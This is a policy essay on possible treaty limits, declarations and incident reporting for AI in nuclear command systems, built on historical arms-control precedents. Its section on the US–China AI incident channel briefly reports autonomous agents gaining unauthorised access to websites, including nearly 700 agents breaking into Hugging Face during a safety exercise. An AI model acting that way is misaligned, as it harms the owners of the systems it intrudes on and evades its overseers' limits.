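*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) gives an account, from inside the International Committee of the Red Cross, of the campaign to ban these weapons. When Sweden and Switzerland first proposed a ban in 1986, most governments knew nothing of the weapons and thought they were science fiction. Their indifference ended when products appeared. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up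 to a kilometre away. In January 1995 the United States had been the only delegation openly opposed to a protocol. After a report by Human Rights Watch and letters from members of Congress, the Pentagon reviewed its position and announced its support on 1 September. Governments adopted the protocol on 13 October, nine years after the first proposal.

The negotiators' longest argument over the definition was about the word "specifically". The Americans proposed to ban lasers "specifically designed" to blind, which they said would include lasers for which blinding was only one of several functions. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The Red Cross persuaded the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, which now covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".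 A nuclear clause would need the same phrase. Without it, a state could argue that the clause doesn't cover a program that orders launches because the program also has another function, such as scheduling maintenance.

Ten states also wanted to ban production of blinding lasers. Four objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the idea was dropped. More ambitious proposals about AI could fail for the same reason. *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (Greene, 2023) calls for the five nuclear-weapon states to lead talks on banning even research and development of semi-autonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Research on software is much harder to observe than a laser factory, so a ban on use and deployment is a more realistic start.

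The ban on blinding lasers has a good record. The US Army stopped its rifle-mounted laser programme in October 1995. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* slightly overstates the case in saying that nobody has ever produced blinding lasers, because Norinco reportedly made about 22 of its devices before stopping in 2000. But the weapon never became common. Armed forces kept their laser range-finders and laser-guided bombs, which is evidence against the claim that banning one use of a technology must hold back its other uses.

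The comparison with blinding lasers has limits. Human Rights Watch, which wants a similar ban on autonomous weapons, concedes that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon and would not have transformed warfare. Armies lost little by giving them up, but a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in a first strike may value automatic retaliation much more.

### A freeze at present uses

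> Each party shall use AI in its nuclear forces only for the functions listed in its declaration of 1 January 2028.

A freeze would stop expansion without requiring negotiators to agree on which uses are dangerous. Its main weakness is that it would block good uses along with bad ones. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* argues that AI could improve early warning and make it easier for forces to survive an attack and retaliate. Suppose one country's older warning software sometimes mistakes a space launch for a missile attack. Under a strict freeze, the country could not add an AI system that tells them apart, and its neighbours would also remain at risk from the false alarms.

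A freeze would also favour whoever is ahead when it begins. A state with few AI systems would have to accept being behind, while the leader would worry about losing the chance to extend its lead. In September 2026, after his Washington summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said that China wanted "to stop our progress because we're leading" and promised that the United States would not slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about AI in general, but a presidential memorandum of 5 June also ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

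Nobody outside the governments concerned knows which country is ahead in applying AI to nuclear forces, so each side could believe that a freeze would favour the other.

Another difficulty is deciding what to freeze. In the Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. They did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both added thousands of warheads during the decade. A freeze on AI functions would leave a similar gap. A state that had declared "analysis of warning data" as a function could replace a simple classifier with a model that also infers the enemy's intentions and suggests a response. A freeze on software versions would close the gap, but it would also stop engineers from fixing errors and security holes. The ABM Treaty avoided this problem by expressly allowing each side to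 modernise and replace its permitted systems.

A freeze might work better if it covered only the steps between a confirmed warning and a launch. This idea has some support even among people who want AI in nuclear forces. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* says the risks of using AI to greatly speed up nuclear decisions, or to reduce human involvement in launches, probably outweigh the benefits. States could freeze those uses for a fixed term without restricting AI in warning and maintenance.

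### New types of system, and the dispute of 1985

> No party shall test or deploy a new type of AI system in its nuclear command, control and communications until the parties have agreed on limits for it.

The ABM Treaty is the most instructive attempt to limit weapons that did not yet exist. In Article V, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. They also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload quickly.

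The negotiators knew that something other than an interceptor missile, such as a powerful laser, might one day destroy warheads. Under Agreed Statement D, one of the clarifications in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the two governments would discuss specific limits on any defences "based on other physical principles" that either side created, and would amend the treaty. This was meant to ensure that neither side deployed such defences in the meantime.

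Article V and Statement D were hard to reconcile, and it was unclear whether the ban on developing and testing space-based defences also applied to a space-based laser. For 13 years American officials told Congress and allied governments that it did. In 1983 Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, many of them space-based. But on 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty authorised developing and testing systems that used new physical concepts, and ruled out only deploying them.

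| Activity with a space-based laser defence | Narrow, traditional reading | Broad reading of 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Legal | Legal |
| Development and testing | Illegal | Legal |
| Deployment | Illegal | Illegal unless both sides agree |

The broad reading had a respectable legal argument behind it. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) argues that if the treaty's ordinary articles already covered future technologies, Statement D would have been superfluous. The negotiating history also gave the broad reading some support. In a secret memo also titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, written to McFarlane the day after the broadcast, Nitze recalled that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems in 1972. The Soviets, who wanted to preserve the freedom that the Reagan administration later claimed, had resisted and reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment alone.

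Critics relied on what the US government had told the Senate when seeking approval of the treaty. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, found no statement in the record that explicitly supported the broad reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* describes objections from the Soviet Union, many European allies and Gerard Smith, the former chief US negotiator, who thought the new reading would gut the treaty. Within weeks, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice, although it considered the broad one justified.

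Nitze himself called the legal question ambiguous, and he saw that a literal reading could hurt the United States. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviets replied that the radar tracked objects in space, which another agreed statement allowed without qualification. The American accusation depended on reading that statement in light of the whole treaty, which the administration now refused to do with Statement D. The five-year, $26 billion research programme it planned did not need the broad reading.

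An AI clause should state explicitly which stages of work its rules on future systems cover. This is harder with software because its stages overlap. Engineers might run a new classifier on old recordings, then connect it to live satellite data without showing anyone the results, and later put its output on a second screen in the warning centre. The first step is clearly a test and the last is arguably deployment. The clause could define deployment as starting when duty officers, commanders or their advisers first see the output during real operations.

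The clause would also need a workable definition of a "new type". Negotiators can identify a new missile by its length, diameter or number of stages, but engineers may update software every week. The most practical solution is to treat a system as new when it takes on a new function or gains the ability to act without approval, so the clause would still need a list of functions.

New START, the American–Russian treaty of 2010, had a much weaker rule. If one side believed the other was creating a new kind of strategic weapon, it could raise the matter in the treaty's consultative commission, but the other side did not have to stop while they talked. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) records that American officials complained to the Senate in 2019 about new Russian weapons that the treaty would not count. New START limited long-range missiles and heavy bombers,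 so it did not cover Poseidon, for example, which is an underwater drone. Poseidon was still not covered when the treaty expired in February 2026.

States might accept a compromise, such as a six-month wait before deploying a new AI function, during which the other parties could ask for consultations. A ban on new functions until every party agrees would let each party veto the others' upgrades, and few governments would sign it. A right only to raise new functions for discussion would probably change nothing.

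### Why a cap on numbers would not work

> Each party shall have no more than 20 AI-enabled systems in its nuclear command, control and communications.

Most nuclear arms control that has succeeded has relied on counting. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The treaty even set a numerical limit for most large phased-array radars, whose average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million.

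Counting works for missiles because launchers are expensive, take a long time to build and last until someone destroys them. Two launchers can fire roughly twice as many missiles as one, so the number of launchers gives some indication of the threat, and a state cannot double that number quickly.

A limit on the number of AI systems would be hard to apply, because a state can copy a program at almost no cost and the parties would have no obvious way to decide where one system ends and the next begins. For example, a single language model might be used to draft briefings, translate intercepted messages and rank targets, while one warning display might combine the output of 12 models. The number of systems would also be a poor measure of danger, since two hundred programs that predict when pumps will fail are less worrying than one used to inform a president whether an attack is under way.

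A cap on the number of AI programs could make nuclear forces less safe. A state might comply by merging several programs into one large model to keep its total below 20. A single fault could then corrupt its warning, planning and communications at the same time, and the state would lose the independent checks that caught past false alarms.

A ceiling on computing power, modeled on the radar formula, would miss small but dangerous programs such as radar classifiers. A cap makes more sense for physical objects. For example, states could limit the number of crewless vehicles that carry nuclear weapons and count them much as they have counted submarines and bombers. The only sensible limit on software that can launch a weapon without human approval is a complete ban.

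### Transfers to other states

> No party shall give to or accept from any other state software made or adapted for nuclear command, control and communications, or the model weights, training data or technical descriptions needed to make that software.

The best-known ban on transfers is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help other states make them. In Article II, the states without nuclear weapons promise not to accept or make them. Binding both giver and receiver is useful because either can then be held responsible for a secret deal.

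The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been fairly successful. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. But the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and his suppliers sold designs and parts for uranium centrifuges to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan had never joined the treaty. The designs were easier to move than the parts, and AI software would be similarly easy to pass on because it also consists almost entirely of information.

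In Article IX of the ABM Treaty, each side promised not to transfer its missile defences to other states, and Agreed Statement G extended this promise to technical descriptions and blueprints "specially worked out" for building them. The same wording would suit AI well because it would cover a model that engineers had trained on missile-warning data, but not the commercial model they started from, which other states may be able to buy or download anyway.

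The blinding laser protocol also bans transfers to armed groups as well as states. According to *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), it was the first agreement to outlaw both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon. Austria had argued for the transfer ban, saying that a party might otherwise supply the weapon to a state that had not joined and was free to use it. The same could happen with nuclear software if, say, China joined an agreement and North Korea did not.

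Alliances would be the main obstacle to a complete ban on transferring AI for nuclear forces. In 1972 the United States insisted that Article IX of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set no precedent for offensive weapons, whose transfer it called "a far more complex issue". It had sold Polaris missiles to Britain, and British submarines still carry American-made missiles. A complete ban might stop the two countries from sharing planning or maintenance software for these missiles. Russia and China could have a similar objection, since Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system.

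Some transfers would make everyone safer. If a state with poor warning software received a better program from an ally, it would be less likely to launch in response to a false alarm. A ban on transfers should probably cover software for targeting, launch orders and retaliation, and exempt tools that only detect errors or prevent unauthorised use.

### AI attacks on another state's command system

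The limits discussed so far apply to a state's own nuclear forces or to what it gives its allies. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang proposed a rule about what a state's AI does to an adversary's nuclear forces. Their paired essays appeared in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before the Washington summit.

Under Sisson's rule, only humans could start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, Jiang proposes red lines against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems or deciding to use nuclear weapons. He would also add protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate before people can intervene.

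A clause based on these ideas might read:

> No party shall allow software to begin an attack on another party's nuclear command, control and communications, or to extend an attack to them, unless a person has authorised that target.

The wording on extending an attack matters because nuclear and conventional forces share many networks. An officer might approve an operation against an air defence system, and the software might then follow a connection into the nuclear command system. The officer would then have started an attack whose most dangerous target no human had chosen.

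Both proposals leave a large gap because they would still allow a leader to order such an attack. A radar screen that goes blank during a crisis is just as frightening to the victim whether a person or a machine made the decision. The rule might even make things worse in one respect, because if both countries believed that only humans could start these attacks, each would have less reason to suspect an accident when its own systems failed. Jiang's hotline is therefore essential to the idea, since a government needs a way to say quickly that its software has gone wrong.

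Article XII of the ABM Treaty banned interference with the other side's national technical means of verification, whether a person or a machine caused it. The treaty also directed the Standing Consultative Commission to consider cases of "unintended interference". Later nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow repeated the ban, and New START was the last to contain it.

That rule protected systems used for verification, only some of which provide early warning. It did not cover command posts or the links that carry launch orders. A modern version could ban all attacks on NC3, including those that people order. This would be much better for stability than a ban on autonomous attacks alone, but states are much less likely to agree to it. Armed forces value the option of disrupting an enemy's launch, and in a conventional war they may be tempted to attack a satellite that serves both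 conventional and nuclear forces.

The narrower rule has better prospects because armed forces would give up very little under it. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. This resembles Jiang's hotline, although the published statements don't mention nuclear systems. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the understanding that Bessent described in November. Taken literally, that understanding would already rule out a cyberattack started by software alone.

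Some experts would rather keep this kind of bargaining out of the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) favors a modest exchange of technical practices on topics such as reliability and misuse, without a negotiated deal. This exchange could start sooner and would help engineers on both sides, but neither government would learn from it what the other had promised its software would not attack.

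### Keeping the limits up to date

An objection to all these limits is that AI changes too fast for a treaty. The main reply is again that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement signed now would apply to uses that are still taking shape. Perry World House adds that companies' standards and testing methods are partly public, so a treaty could cite them more easily than the details of a secret programme.

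The argument about slow adoption is convincing for warning satellites and launch systems, which governments buy and certify slowly. It is less convincing for the commercial language models that Shanahan worries about, because an analyst can start using a new one as soon as it is available on an office computer. The June memorandum is also meant to make the Pentagon adopt AI faster. Slower change in the formal systems means that a larger share of the new AI reaching nuclear decisions will come through ordinary offices.

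Scheduled reviews would help. The ABM Treaty required one every five years. At the first, in 1977, the two governments agreed that the treaty was working well and needed no amendment. But the argument over Statement D began between reviews, in 1985, when an American official announced a new interpretation on television. An AI agreement should therefore let any party call a special review, and require each party to raise any new interpretation with the others before acting on it.

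Five years would also be a long time to wait to change a list of AI functions. The parties could review the list every two years and put it in an annex that they can amend without ratifying the treaty again. A freeze could expire at each review unless the parties renewed it, so that no party would be stuck with inferior warning software for long. The ban on software that launches nuclear weapons should not expire, because better technology would not remove the reason for it.

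## Declarations, notifications and incident reports

Limits on AI functions mean little if no party knows which functions the others have automated. A treaty could therefore require declarations (regular statements of what a state has or does) and notifications (messages about single events, such as an exercise or an accident). Five such duties are plausible, listed here from least to most intrusive: publishing doctrine, declaring each year which functions use AI, describing tests and safeguards, giving notice of major changes and exercises, and reporting malfunctions.

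### Published doctrine

The least demanding obligation would be to publish a policy on AI in nuclear forces, which resolution 80/23 already asks states to do voluntarily. The policy could leave out how particular systems work, but to be useful it would have to cover specifics, such as whether an analyst must look at the sensor data before a warning goes out and whether software can raise alert levels.

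A false policy declaration might take a long time to expose. Contract notices, budget requests and officers' remarks can contradict it, but outsiders learned about the Soviet Perimeter system mainly from former officers, years after it entered service. A false American declaration is also more likely to be exposed than a Chinese one, because American budget documents and congressional hearings reveal far more than anything China publishes.

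Public statements are at the easy end of a set of scales in a study for the US State Department by the Institute for Security and Technology. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, ran a tabletop exercise with nuclear and AI experts and sorted the confidence-building measures they proposed into four groups:

- renouncing or limiting AI in certain weapons and military systems, including NC3
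- agreeing on standards for safety and responsible use
- improving hotlines and other crisis communications
- educating officials and sharing knowledge between governments and companies

The study places each measure on a scale, without numerical ratings, from versions that need little effort and international collaboration to versions that need a lot. For limits on AI in NC3, the easy version is a public statement, such as Shanahan's that the United States would not have a Dead Hand with AI, and the hard one is a multilateral agreement signed by the countries with nuclear weapons. Governments can use the scales to see where they could start, but the scales don't measure how much risk each version would remove. That could vary widely even among easy measures, since a hotline could prevent a war and a public statement could have almost no effect.

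### A yearly declaration of functions

Each state would declare every year which functions on the treaty's list it uses AI for, and explain in a sentence or two what the software does. The other parties would receive the full declaration in confidence, and the public could get a shorter version. States could keep suppliers, locations and software versions secret.

New START is the best recent model for declarations. The United States and Russia had to report their deployed warheads, missiles and delivery systems within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and update the database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). The Congressional Research Service explains that the database identified the numbers, types and locations of everything the treaty limited. The two governments also exchanged, for the first time, the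 actual number of warheads loaded on their missiles. They published only totals of this data.

Notifications kept the database current between updates. The Arms Control Association reported in the treaty's first year that a country had to send one, for example, when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports 21,727 notifications in the first ten years, or about six a day, along with 328 on-site inspections. The pandemic halted inspections in April 2020, but the notifications continued, and the Federation judged that notifications and satellites provided adequate verification in the meantime.

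The data declared under New START was credible because each side could check it. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* of 2012 describes how inspections confirmed the declared figures and satellites supported both. A declaration about software would be much harder to check, since satellites cannot photograph a classifier as they can a missile silo.

A false entry in a declaration could still be discovered in other ways. A contractor's employee might disclose it, or a state might report a malfunction in a system it had never declared. An intelligence service might also find out, though its government would have to decide whether revealing the lie was worth exposing the source. The declaration would at least give the other parties a specific signed statement to challenge, which they don't have today when a state says nothing about its software.

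New START also showed how quickly such an exchange can end, though both governments apparently found it easier to give up the reports than the treaty's limits on weapons. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending notifications and data updates, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). It still claimed it would respect the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own twice-yearly data and its notifications on the status and location of its forces, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

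India and Pakistan have a much more modest exchange that has lasted longer. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, including reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of these sites with their latitude and longitude. The lists are confidential, and nobody inspects the sites. Each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. But the exchange continued despite the 1999 Kargil war and the fighting of May 2025, and took place for the 35th time in January 2026.

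One probable reason is that each side has promised not to attack the sites the other lists. An AI agreement could copy this by linking the declaration to the ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. If a state declared its warning software, the other parties would explicitly promise not to attack it, but undeclared software would get no such promise. States may object that the declaration would be a convenient list of targets if war came. India and Pakistan accept that risk for reactors, which are hard to hide anyway, but they might not accept it for software. The entry should therefore describe what a system does without revealing where it runs.

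### Tests and safeguards

A yearly list shows where a state uses AI, but not whether it does so carefully. States would therefore also have to describe how engineers tested each system, what faults they found, who approved it, and what happens if it fails. They would share the full description with the other parties in confidence, but could keep raw test data and unrepaired weaknesses secret.

Technical participants in the exercise by Wehsener and colleagues thought that states could agree on open testing standards without revealing sensitive methods. They also expected that governments in a race would cut corners on testing, which is a good reason to ask governments about it. The hardest testing measure on the study's scale is a multilateral agreement on common standards, with inspections to verify compliance.

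Under a compromise in New START, each side shared telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, from up to five of its launches a year, and chose which launches to share. States could similarly share the results of a few AI tests of their choice. Each would pick flattering ones, but the others would still learn what kind of test it considers adequate.

In September 2026 Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called for military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on what they have done to reduce the risks, with independent audits to ensure that they follow best practice. He does not specify who would receive the reports or choose the auditors, and the value of the proposal depends heavily on both. Auditors from the same country could examine secret systems, as the US Government Accountability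 Office does when it audits nuclear programmes and publishes shortened versions of its classified findings. Russia and China publish nothing comparable, so rivals would have little reason to trust a domestic audit in either country. Foreign auditors would be more credible, but their audits would effectively be inspections.

A false description of testing is most likely to come out after an accident, when investigators or journalists ask how testing missed the fault. National auditors might find it earlier, but their government could keep the finding secret.

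### A specimen declaration

Suppose a state uses an AI tool to sort the heat signals its early-warning satellites detect. The invented entry below combines the yearly declaration with the description of tests and safeguards.

| Field | Entry | What a rival learns | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Sorts heat signals into missile launches, space launches and natural sources | Where AI enters the warning process | Little |
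| In service since | 2028 | Whether the tool is new | Little without an exact date |
| Output | A label and a confidence score on the duty officer's screen | Whether software or a person issues the warning | Little |
| Connections | None to systems that set alert levels or send launch orders | Whether a fault could spread to the weapons | Little |
| Human step | An analyst views the original image before the centre issues a warning | Whether anyone can catch an error | Some, since an attacker could try to swamp the analysts |
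| Independent check | Ground radars that do not use the tool | Whether one fault could produce a confirmed warning | High if the entry names the radars |
| Fallback | Older rule-based software | Whether the state would be blind without the tool | High if the entry says how long switching takes |
| False alarms in tests | None in 150,000 harmless events | How likely the state is to misread a harmless event | Low as a total, higher if broken down by cause |
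| Missed launches in tests | Withheld | How well the state can detect a real attack | Very high |
| Alarm threshold | Withheld | Little | Very high |
| Training data | Recorded launches and simulations | Whether the tool relies partly on invented data | High if the entry names the sources |
| Supplier, version and model weights | Withheld | Little | Very high |

The fields on connections, human steps and independent checks would reassure a rival most. It mainly fears that a glitch will lead to a launch against it, and these fields describe the safeguards meant to prevent that. An attacker gains little from knowing, for example, that an analyst looks at the image.

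The withheld fields would mostly help an attacker deceive or disable the tool. If it missed 1 launch in 1,000 overall, but 1 in 20 when there was thick cloud over the launch site, an attacker who knew this would wait for cloud. With the model weights, the numbers set during training, an attacker's engineers could work out which decoys the tool would mistake for missiles, or which disguises would make it overlook a real one. The supplier's name would identify a company to attack. Wehsener and colleagues warn that many defence contractors are digitally vulnerable and that an adversary's operatives may target them.

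The entry on false alarms is harder to classify. The rival can use a single total to judge how much to worry. A breakdown by cause might reveal that the tool often mistakes one type of space rocket for a missile. The rival could then make sure to announce launches of that rocket, which would make both countries safer, but it could also use the rocket to set off alarms on purpose. Privately warning the country that launches the rocket would probably be better than including the breakdown in a declaration that every party reads.

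States should always report the number of test events with the result. If a tool raises no false alarm in 150,000 independent events, its true false-alarm rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 1 in 50,000 (the usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of events). If a state claimed the same rate after only 2,000 events, the other parties could see that its tests did not support the claim, because the same calculation gives a limit of only about 1 in 670. A state could still invent the number of events, and the calculation assumes that the test events resemble the ones the tool will meet in service.

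Response times could expose a state that falsely declares that a person reviews warning data before its forces go on alert. If its bombers went on alert within seconds of a missile test elsewhere, rivals would have reason to doubt that an analyst had looked at the image of the launch first.

### Notice of changes and exercises

Yearly declarations soon go out of date, so states would also have to notify each other of major changes. A change could count as major if it gave AI a new function, removed a step performed by a human or replaced a fallback. Routine updates and security fixes would not require notice. Notifications would be confidential between the parties and could leave out the technical reasons for the change.

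Washington and Moscow already have a channel for this sort of message. In 1987 they agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. The centres opened in 1988 and work around the clock. They exchange written messages in fixed formats, which suits routine notices better than a leaders' hotline. They carried the New START notifications, and since 2013 they have also been available for messages about cyber incidents.

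Under the 1988 agreement on missile launches, each side uses the centres to give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. It states the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, but need not explain the purpose of the test or what the missile carries. A 1989 agreement added 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. These notices reveal very little, and both sides want to avoid a test being mistaken for an attack.

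China also signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009. It gave the United States some warning before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, although no treaty required it to.

A notification is only useful if it reaches the people monitoring for attacks. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that looked as if it might be a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

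Engineers could now solve that problem by feeding launch notices into the warning software, which would compare each detection with the list of expected launches and label the matches. Hiding the matches would be dangerous, because an attacker could announce a test and fire a real weapon at the stated time. The officer should still see every detection, with any label shown next to it.

Unlike a launch notice, a notice of a software change could help an attacker choose when to strike, because a new system is often least reliable in its first weeks. The notice could therefore give a three-month period instead of a date. Other states also have no good way to check it. They can detect a missile test by radar and a large exercise by its aircraft and radio traffic, but engineers can replace the software in a warning centre without anyone outside noticing. The duty to report exercises would work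 much as it does today, but compliance with the duty to report software changes would rest largely on trust.

### Reports of malfunctions

The most intrusive duty is to report failures quickly, because a state would have to admit a weakness at the moment it matters most.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Each side must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or related communications, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent messages go over the hotline between the two governments. The agreement has no expiry date.

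This wording applies to any technology, so it already covers some AI failures involving the United States and Russia. If an American classifier reported missiles that did not exist, or if a program began to interfere with Russian warning radars, the 1971 agreement could require one country to notify the other. No other pair of nuclear-armed states has quite the same duty. Extending the 1971 agreement to China might be easier than negotiating a new agreement about AI.

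The weakness of this duty to report is that it applies only when there is a risk of war, which each state judges for itself. The United States did not report its false alarm of November 1979, which was caused by exercise data, and Leonid Brezhnev sent Jimmy Carter a worried message only after the American press had reported it. The United States could argue that its officers had found the error within minutes and that no risk of war had arisen. The Soviet Union did not report its own false alarm of 1983 either, and it became publicly known only in the 1990s.

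India and Pakistan agreed in 2007 to notify each other immediately of accidents involving nuclear weapons. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead, so the 2007 agreement did not clearly apply. The two countries' agreement on missile tests covers only ballistic missiles. India publicly admitted the accident two days later, after Pakistan had announced that an object had crossed the border. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately.

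These cases suggest that a new agreement should require reports of events that leave less room for judgement. It could require a state to report whenever AI produced a false warning that reached anyone with the power to change alert levels, or whenever software acted on nuclear forces without the required authorisation. If the other side might see the consequences, such as bombers starting their engines, the state would have minutes to send a first message to whichever state was most likely to be alarmed. It would have perhaps 30 days to send all parties a written account, and could keep the technical cause secret until it had repaired the fault.

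Other states would probably discover an unreported malfunction if it changed the behaviour of forces they can observe, or if someone told the press, as in 1979, but they would probably never hear of an error that a duty officer caught in thirty seconds. Yet near misses are the best evidence of how well people and AI work together. Governments might find it easier to accept a separate yearly count of such errors, without dates or details.

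The United States and Russia once planned to go further and compare warnings as they happened. From late December 1999 to mid-January 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado, in case old computers mishandled the change of date and caused false alarms. In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would exchange processed data on missile launches, including the time, area and estimated point of impact. The centre never opened. The two governments argued over taxes and legal liability for the building work, and their relations then worsened, partly because of American missile defence plans.

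The idea is worth reviving for AI. The two countries' classifiers would have different sensors and training data, so they would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. If the Russian tool reported a launch from Norway and the American one did not, the officers could ask each other about it before either side alerted its president. This would help most with launches by third countries and with natural events. If Russia's tool reported an attack from the United States, an American officer's assurance that there was none would be worth much less, because the officer would say the same during a real attack.

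### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The newest arrangement of this kind is between the United States and China. Their governments first agreed to talk about AI in November 2023 and held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. When Trump visited China in May 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue again, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

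The two leaders agreed at the summit to set up the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, but the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident.

Before the summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* described two possible uses for the hotline. One government could warn the other about a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, or explain that one of its own autonomous systems had done something that might look like an attack. The second use would be very helpful in a nuclear crisis and resembles the duty in the 1971 agreement, except that the hotline is voluntary. War on the Rocks points out that the hotline has no means of verification or enforcement, so it is a confidence-building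 measure, not arms control.

Little is known about what has happened since. On 10 November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents. His wording suggests that it was not yet running. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what the recipient of an alert should do. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear from public accounts whether this was the exchange planned for that month. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open, and there was no public record of its use.

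Governments will find it difficult to agree on which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce many alerts, since companies have already reported several such incidents in 2026. In one, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If there are too many alerts, officials could overlook one about an early-warning satellite.

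Triolo also thinks both countries would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, because a government cannot share information it doesn't have. The same problem exists inside armed forces. A commander who expects blame for a malfunction may report it late or not at all, so the foreign ministry may not learn of it in time to notify the other country.

This may also be the wrong channel for a nuclear malfunction. Bessent and He, who handled the September talks, are economic officials with no role in nuclear command. Melanie Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders. After the summit, China's foreign ministry said the two sides would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reported. That military link might suit nuclear incidents better,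 if both sides answer calls during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Two recent proposals try to make the channel more dependable. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends keeping it voluntary and limited to technical information, and using it regularly outside emergencies so that staff on both sides stay in practice. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. Those talks were held again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), and the participants have settled the agenda for a 2027 meeting.

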